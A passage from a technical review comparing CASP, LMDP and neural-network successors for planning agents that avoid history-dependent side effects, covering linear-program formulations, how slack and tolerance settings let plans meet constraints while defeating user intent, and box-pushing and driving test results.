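The policy in the puddle example acts at random, which is often necessary. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, by Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, gives a small example with a slack of 0.3. The only deterministic policy within the slack has a secondary cost of 1.0, while a policy that takes the other path 30 percent of the time lowers it to 0.7. CASP doesn't need to randomise when the tolerance is zero for every harmful category, because the constraint then forbids every action that could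 end a trip in one of those categories, leaving an ordinary MDP.

The program has one variable for each combination of node, state and action, so their number grows linearly with the number of nodes. The driving grid has 450 states, seven nodes and eight actions (four directions at two speeds), which gives 25,200 variables and 3,150 flow constraints. Exact counters for the 25 percent rule would need about 1.8 million variables. The number of coefficients can grow with the square of the number of nodes, because a learned controller may have transitions from any node to any other.

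Larger problems may need a different solver. Miura and colleagues compared a linear program over all states with a heuristic search that adds states only when the current best plan reaches them. On a racetrack problem with 74,636 states, the linear program took 362 to 884 seconds, depending on the slack, while the search took 30 seconds or less. On a smaller track, where the search had to generate more than half of the states, the linear program was faster at two of the three slack settings. CASP might benefit from such a search because many node-state pairs never occur.

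### The box-wrapping test

Srivastava and colleagues compared CASP with LMDP, the programme's earlier method of ranking the task above side effects, on two tiny box-pushing grids of 4 by 1 and 4 by 2 cells. The side effect was Markovian: the robot dirtied the rug whenever it pushed an unwrapped box over it. The slack was 5, the tolerance was 0 and the discount factor was 0.99. Wrapping the box costs 5, so the robot could just afford it. (The loss is in fact slightly below 5, because wrapping postpones the remaining costs and they then count for a little less.)

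CASP wrapped the box and caused no side effects. LMDP didn't wrap it, even with a perfect model of the side effects. LMDP divides the slack among the states and allows each one a loss of only

$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\zeta=(1-0.99)\times 5=0.05$$

In each state, LMDP discards every action that is worse than the best one by more than 0.05. Wrapping is worse by almost 5, so LMDP discards it before it evaluates side effects. The user would have to raise the slack to nearly 500 to make wrapping possible.

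The division has a purpose, which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, explain. LMDP's planner chooses an action in each state separately and keeps no account of the slack it has already used elsewhere. If every state could use the full 5, the agent might lose 5 on every step, which comes to 130 over a 30-step trip after discounting. With 0.05 per state, even an agent that makes the worst permitted choice forever loses at most

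$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\eta=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}=\zeta$$

This limit holds from every state, including those the agent reaches by bad luck, whereas CASP limits only the expected loss at the start of a trip. A CASP plan could lose 50 whenever the car slides into one particular street, if that happens on at most one trip in ten. Wray and colleagues describe their own limit as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice.

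The division of slack is a limitation of one algorithm for LMDP, though Srivastava and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of LMDP itself. Miura and colleagues agree that per-state limits rule out too many actions, and note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their method keeps the ranking of objectives but drops the per-state limits. It first finds the best value for the task, then minimises the secondary cost in a constrained program that lets the agent use the whole slack wherever it is most useful. With a slack of 5, such a planner could wrap the box.

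The test also may not isolate the effect of the division. The box-pushing state doesn't record whether the box is wrapped, and LMDP has no controller to track it. If LMDP used that state, its penalty for crossing the rug was the same whether or not the box was wrapped, so wrapping the box gave no benefit, however much slack LMDP had.

### What slack and tolerance do

In LMDP, more slack generally means fewer side effects. When Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the minimum needed to avoid all harm, the average penalty tended to fall as the slack rose. More slack does not have this effect in CASP, because CASP's slack has no influence on which plan is best.

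Doubling the slack changes nothing when CASP's program already has a solution, because the program already maximises the task reward and the slack constraint only requires that reward to be at least $V^*-\zeta$. If the best plan within the tolerances meets this requirement, the program returns it. Otherwise, no plan within the tolerances meets it, and the program returns nothing. The box-pushing results for zero tolerance fit this. CASP found no plan with a slack of 15 percent of the optimal cost, but it found plans without side effects at both 20 and 25 percent.

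Tolerance does change the plan. Suppose wrapping the box costs 5, a dirty rug counts once per trip, and there is no discounting. The best plan then leaves the box unwrapped as often as the tolerance allows:

| Tolerance | Trips with a dirty rug | Expected loss | Result with slack 5 | Result with slack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | plan returned | no plan |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4 | plan returned | no plan |
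| 0.4 | 40% | 3 | plan returned | plan returned |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | plan returned | plan returned |

With a slack of 5 and a tolerance of 0.4, the robot dirties the rug on 40 percent of trips, although the user would have accepted the extra cost of keeping it clean every time. This happens because the program's solution uses the full tolerance whenever doing so lowers the cost at all. It is therefore best to start with the lowest tolerances and no slack constraint, check the loss, and raise the tolerances only if the loss is unacceptable. A user who wants as little harm as the slack allows can instead swap the objective and the constraint, as Miura and colleagues do, and minimise the weighted sum of the harmful $y(c)$ subject to the slack.

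A tolerance of zero can be too strict for a learned controller. If the agent fills gaps in the data by adding a small constant to every count for both $\delta$ and $\omega$, it predicts some chance of harm on every completed trip, so no plan that finishes can meet that tolerance.

False alarms of this kind might also explain an odd result in the box-pushing tests. Srivastava and colleagues report that, with 15 percent slack and tolerances of 0.1 and above, the plans from the eight-node controller avoided all side effects. If those plans were harmless, they should also have been available at zero tolerance, but CASP found no solution there. The controller may have predicted a little harm on trips that had none.

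### Meeting the constraints without serving the user

The program limits the discounted frequencies of the categories that the controller assigns at the end of a trip. A user is more likely to care about how many trips go wrong and how badly. Under the formulas, these can differ from the limited frequencies in several ways, even if the controller makes no mistakes.

Because of discounting, a tolerance can allow harm on a larger share of trips than its value suggests. A category that the controller outputs on step $H$ adds only $\gamma^{H-1}$ to $y(c)$. For a 30-step trip with $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 0.75, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows harm on 0.1/0.75, or about 13 percent, of such trips. At 100 steps it allows harm on 27 percent, and from 231 steps on it allows harm on every trip. A tolerance of $p\,\gamma^{H-1}$ limits harm to a share $p$ of trips that take at most $H$ steps, which gives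 0.075 for 10 percent of 30-step trips. A tolerance of zero needs no adjustment for discounting.

The controller doesn't output a category until the trip ends, so a car that splashes everyone and then circles forever has $y(c)=0$ for every category. Only the slack prevents this. Driving fast has a cost of 1 per step, so circling forever has a discounted cost of 100, compared with 26 for a 30-step trip. A slack of 25 percent allows an extra cost of 6.5, far less than the extra 74 for circling forever. For a trip of more than 160 fast steps, however, the same percentage would allow the car to circle forever. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly warn that a very high slack in LMDP can let the agent neglect its task.

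Even on short trips, the slack doesn't rule out occasional failures to arrive, because it limits an average. Suppose the tolerance for severe side effects is zero and there is a 1 percent chance that the car, driving fast, slides into a puddle next to pedestrians. After the slide, the car can avoid a severe category only by never reaching the goal. Slowing down for one step would prevent the slide, at a discounted cost of between 0.75 and 1, depending on when the car slows. Planning to circle forever after a slide has an expected cost of 0.01 × 74 = 0.74. That is slightly lower, so the program selects the second plan, and one car in a hundred splashes pedestrians and never arrives.

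The undiscounted linear program that Miura and colleagues use would solve both problems. It counts visits without discounting and requires the expected number of arrivals at the goal to be 1. Applied to CASP's joint states, it would make $y(c)$ the actual share of trips in category $c$ and force every plan to finish. It works only if at least one plan always reaches the goal and never finishing has an infinite cost. The second condition holds in both test problems because every action before the goal has a positive cost.

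The remaining difficulties come from the categories. Under the 25 percent rule, a trip with 3 splashes in 10 steps has a mild side effect. If the car adds two clean steps, it has 3 splashes in 12 steps, which is exactly 25 percent and no longer counts as a side effect. The longer trip causes just as much splashing and delays the passenger. With the costs in the driving tests, the planner would not add these steps, because slowing down for one puddle adds 1 to the cost and two extra fast steps add 2. It would add them if a slow step cost 4 instead of 2. A fixed limit on the number of splashes removes this incentive, since extra steps don't reduce that number.

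A fixed limit doesn't discourage further splashes once the car has exceeded it. Each trip has only one category, so the first splash near pedestrians makes the trip severe and later splashes add nothing to $y(c)$. The primary objective favours driving fast, so from then on the best plan is to drive fast through every puddle on the way. With a tolerance of 0.1, the program may return a plan in which most trips are clean and about one in eight splashes everyone along the route, whereas the user might have expected an occasional splash. Splitting the severe category by number of splashes, with a lower tolerance for the worst trips, would discourage this, although the controller would then need more nodes and more labelled examples.

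## Judging the result and choosing between methods

Srivastava and colleagues tested CASP's plans on the 15-by-15 box-pushing and navigation grids, with zero tolerance for mild and severe side effects and a slack of 15, 20 or 25 percent of the optimal cost. They simulated each plan 10,000 times and counted the runs with a side effect, then did the same for the original plan and two versions of LMDP. One version had the exact penalties, and the other learned them from approval feedback. Both versions planned to avoid Markovian side effects, the only kind LMDP can handle, but the simulations counted history-dependent side effects.

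### Side-effect rates after planning

| Plan | Slack | Box pushing: mild | Box pushing: severe | Navigation: mild | Navigation: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| LMDP, learned penalties | 15% | 2% | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| LMDP, learned penalties | 20% | 3% | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| LMDP, learned penalties | 25% | 3% | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| LMDP, exact penalties | 15% | 95% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
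| LMDP, exact penalties | 20% | 3% | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| LMDP, exact penalties | 25% | 3% | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| CASP | 15% | no plan | no plan | 0% | 0% |
| CASP | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CASP | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CASP caused no side effects whenever it found a plan, while LMDP barely changed the original side-effect rates. The 99 percent entries are probably too low, because their standard deviations match what one to three runs without side effects in 10,000 would produce.

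In the LMDP row with exact penalties and 15 percent slack, the mild and severe rates are the reverse of those in every other row. Srivastava repeats the figures in the thesis without explaining them. If they are correct, LMDP kept most of the rug clean with the least slack but couldn't with more. It's more likely that someone swapped the two numbers. Either way, about 97 percent of the runs had a side effect.

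The lack of a box-pushing plan at 15 percent slack may simply be due to the cost of the protective sheet. If wrapping the box, at a cost of 5, was the lowest-cost way to keep the rug clean, the optimal cost of the task was between about 25 and 33, so 15 percent slack allowed less than 5 in extra cost.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Markovian side effects, where any push of the box over the rug or any fast drive through a puddle counts as harm. Controllers with four nodes were enough. The original plan caused harm in 97 percent of box-pushing runs and in every navigation run. LMDP did no better than 96.9 percent in box pushing and 100 percent in navigation. In box pushing, CASP again found no plan at 15 percent slack and caused no harm at 20 and 25 percent. In navigation, it caused harm in 5 runs out of 10,000 at all three levels of slack. Since the tolerance was zero, either the controller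 failed to detect the harm in those runs or the solver treated a tiny frequency as zero.

In the thesis, Srivastava varied the tolerances and the number of nodes at 15 percent slack. The three pairs of tolerances for severe and mild side effects were 0.1 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and a looser pair (0.3 and 0.3 in the text, 0.2 and 0.3 in the figure captions). Small controllers did badly. In box pushing, four nodes failed with the loosest pair and six nodes failed with the two looser pairs. In navigation, five nodes gave no plan with the two stricter pairs. The sizes chosen earlier, eight and seven nodes, avoided all side effects with all three pairs.

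That success is a little suspicious for navigation. Driving fast has a lower cost, so a planner with an accurate controller should have used its allowance and splashed on some trips. A harmless route of equal cost is an unlikely explanation, because LMDP with exact penalties would have found one. The controller probably predicted more harm than the plan caused.

### How much the zeros prove

If a plan causes no harm in 10,000 independent runs, its true rate of harm is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, because at that rate a clean record has only a 5 percent chance:

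$$(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.05$$

This bound applies to one plan in one simulator. The simulator used the same transition probabilities as the planner, so it couldn't reveal errors in them. The standard deviations in the results reflect only the difference between harmful and harmless runs of the same plan. They don't measure how much the outcome would vary with a new map or with a controller trained on a different sample of trips.

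A particular concern is that the training sample may have held few trips like those made under the new plan. This mismatch evidently caused no problems on these two grids. For a new problem, the user has to check again after replanning, which outside a simulator means having people label trips made under the new plan. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below 5 percent takes 59 harmless trips in a row, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. If a trip is harmful, the sensible response is to add it to the training data, relearn the controller and plan again. CASP as published goes through these steps only once.

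A more basic weakness in the evidence is that, with zero tolerance, these tests hardly require the agent to track accumulated harm. In box pushing, the mild category starts at 1 percent of the rug, so on a rug of 100 cells or fewer, a single dirty cell is already a side effect. The controller has to remember whether the box is wrapped, but it doesn't have to count dirty cells. In navigation, all the harm in the original plan was severe, and one fast pass near pedestrians is enough to count as severe. A car that never drove fast through a puddle would have met both limits.

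The results therefore show that CASP can find a harmless plan where LMDP, as tested, could not, but not that CASP can use the freedom the 25 percent rule allows, for example by speeding through a few empty puddles to save time. A plan that stayed within the rule and had a lower cost than a plan made under a complete ban on splashing would be evidence of that. Srivastava and colleagues report how often each plan caused harm, but not its cost.

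### Two accounts of LMDP

Another 2023 paper, *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* by Low, Kumar and Sanner, reports much better results for LMDP. It compares their method with LMDP trained on strict approval feedback. The side effects were Markovian, and each harmful action carried a penalty of 5 or 10. The table gives averages over five versions of each task.

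| Method | Box pushing: reward | Box pushing: penalty | Driving: reward | Driving: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDP | −30.43 | 0.76 | −26.59 | 8.24 |
| Low, Kumar and Sanner | −26.80 | 0.30 | −25.78 | 2.97 |

Every box-pushing run with a side effect incurs a penalty of at least 5, so an average penalty of 0.76 means that at most about 15 percent of runs had one. Srivastava and colleagues found side effects in 97 percent. The driving results don't necessarily conflict, because the average penalty could be 8.24 even if every trip caused some harm.

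The tasks share a name but differ in important ways. Low, Kumar and Sanner followed the set-up of the 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which mentions no protective sheet. In that set-up, the robot avoids harm by choosing its route, and some harmless routes may be almost as efficient as the most efficient one. In the tests of Srivastava and colleagues, the robot may have needed the sheet, and LMDP's slack per state is too small to allow its use.

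The discount factor also differs, so each state gets 5 percent of the total slack at the 2022 value of 0.95 but only 1 percent at the 2023 value of 0.99. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculated the minimum slack needed to avoid all harm, whereas Srivastava and colleagues set the slack at fixed percentages.

These differences may not be enough to explain the gap. Slowing down for one puddle adds 1 to the cost. On a 30-step trip with a slack of 25 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, LMDP allows a loss of only about 0.065 per state, so it never slows down, which explains its failure in the navigation tests. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a slack of 15 percent, which Saisubramanian and colleagues describe as the usual upper end, the allowance is still only about 0.12. By the published formula, LMDP shouldn't have slowed down in the 2022 driving tests either, yet it reduced the penalties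 there. Perhaps it found routes around the puddles that didn't add to the cost, or the 2022 program didn't divide the slack as the formula prescribes. Running both programs on the same maps would show why the results differ.

Until someone does this, CASP's margin over LMDP is weak evidence of how good CASP is. That margin may mostly reflect how badly one version of LMDP handles a large one-off cost.

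### Successors that use neural networks

Low, Kumar and Sanner replace the finite state controller with a recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory step by step and summarizes it as a list of numbers. The network works directly on states and actions, so designers don't need to supply a list of true-or-false statements. Like CASP, it learns from labels for whole trajectories, but it can also handle continuous states.

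A second network chooses the actions. During training, the program gives predicted harm a weight in the objective and increases that weight for as long as harm exceeds the user's limit. Because the harm predictor is a smooth function and the transition model is known, the program can calculate how a small change in the action at each step would change the predicted harm. A simpler version without this calculation makes every action in a harmful trajectory less likely, including those that did not contribute to the harm. Its average penalty in box pushing was 59, compared with 0.30 for the full method.

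The limit applies to the undiscounted share of harmful trajectories, which avoids the mismatch between CASP's tolerance and the number of trips that go wrong. In one continuous test, an agent had to reach a goal beyond a dirty zone and could spend at most one time step in the zone. In another, a heating system had to keep a server room from staying above 21°C for more than one step in a row. The target was for 95 percent of trajectories to be harmless. The method almost always met this target in the first test, and in the second, most of its five training runs ended with a safe policy.

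The drawback of the predictors is that each needed about 200,000 labelled trajectories, compared with 75 and 300 for CASP's controllers. At ten seconds per label, a person would need 50 minutes to label 300 trajectories and over 550 hours to label 200,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the predictors, because CASP's tasks were small grids and its designers had already reduced every step to a few relevant facts.

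Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, do not require a known transition model. Their network estimates the probability that each step is safe given the steps before it, and the product of these probabilities is the predicted chance that the whole trajectory is safe. Three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 give a trajectory a 0.49 chance of being safe, and the middle step is clearly the main source of risk. The policy also receives the network's summary of the past, much as CASP's policy receives the controller node. Without the summary, the policy did worse on three of the tasks.

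This method used about 400,000 script-labelled trajectories per task. It also assumes that a trajectory is unsafe if any part of it is. That suits rules about a recent window, such as a limit on the time spent outside a zone during the last 20 steps, but not the 25 percent rule, under which a trip can begin with a splash and still end as harmless.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) reduces the labelling with a method of the same name that needs only an "accept" or "reject" label on a trajectory or on its first part. The method predicts the chance that no violation has happened yet and assigns each step a cost based on the drop in that chance. If the chance falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at one step, the step's factor is 0.5 and its cost is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. To have at least 90 percent of trajectories accepted, the method keeps the average total cost below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. This limit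 is cautious and can exclude a policy that meets the 90 percent target. If the predicted chance is 1 for nine trajectories in ten and 0.01 for the tenth, the average chance is just over 90 percent, but the average cost is 0.46, so the method would reject the policy.

TraCeS also deals with the mismatch between old training data and new behaviour. As the policy changes, TraCeS selects the new trajectories with the least certain predictions, obtains labels for them and retrains.

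Low, Gong and Kumar tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks in which an episode was acceptable if a hidden cost stayed within 25. In their main comparison, which covered eight of the tasks, the method's average cost was within the limit on every task, while the average for a simpler method with the same information exceeded it on five. These averages don't show how many individual episodes exceeded the limit.

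The eight tasks took about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories each, on top of a dataset for initial training. Each trajectory had a verdict every 20 steps, so there were many more verdicts than trajectories. In a small trial with a human judge, 100 labelled trajectories per training run were enough for TraCeS to do better than the two methods it was compared with at keeping a simulated runner from falling.

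*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents one of those rival methods. The method learns a cost for each step from feedback on trajectories, but according to Low, Gong and Kumar, the user must already know the limit on the total cost. In their tests, it stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. TraCeS earned more reward on five of those seven.

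### Choosing a method

There is no direct comparison between CASP and the methods in the three papers by Low and co-authors, although Akshat Kumar co-wrote all four papers. The only baseline that CASP shares with any of those methods is LMDP, whose scores conflict. The choice therefore depends on what each method needs.

| Method | Transition model | States | Labelled trajectories in tests | Harm it can represent |
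|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | required | discrete | 75 and 300 | any rule for a completed trip that fits in a few nodes |
| Low, Kumar and Sanner | required | discrete or continuous | about 200,000 | any rule for a completed trip that the network can learn |
| Low and Kumar | not required | continuous | about 400,000 per task | unsafe if any part is unsafe |
| Chirra and colleagues | not required | continuous | about 3,200 to 15,200 per task | total cost above a known limit |
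| TraCeS | not required | continuous | about 2,700 to 5,800 per task | a violation that cannot be undone |

The last two rows come from the tests of Low, Gong and Kumar and leave out the initial training data.

Some users need none of these methods. A user who wants no splashes at all can forbid fast driving through puddles, which is a Markovian rule. Memory becomes useful when the user accepts some harm but objects to too much of it.

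If the designers can write down the rule for "too much", they can also build the automaton by hand instead of learning it. The following two methods use a given automaton, and neither discovers a rule that the designers don't know. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) derives safety conditions from the automaton, so that the agent must avoid whatever triggers a transition to a state from which the task cannot succeed. *RLAF* (2025) uses the automaton to rank pieces of trajectories, and the agent learns its reward from these rankings without any human labels.

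CASP is a good first choice for a small, discrete problem with a reliable transition model and only a few hundred labels. Its linear program finds the best plan for the learned controller and detects when none exists, whereas if a neural network fails to reach a safe policy, one may still exist. Srivastava and colleagues also argue that a finite state controller is easier to explain than a neural network. A person can at least read through the transitions of seven nodes, though the learning algorithm doesn't label the nodes with their meanings.

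For continuous states, TraCeS looks like the better starting point if the harm is permanent. Dirt on the rug is permanent because the robot never cleans it up, and so is exceeding a fixed limit on splashes. Breaking the 25 percent rule isn't, because clean driving can bring the share back down. A user could make the violation permanent by redefining it as "the trip has ended with too many splashes" and labeling only completed trips. But TraCeS would then have to assign all the blame to the final step, and the user would lose its main advantage, which is assigning blame step by step. Replacing the percentage with a fixed limit is probably easier.
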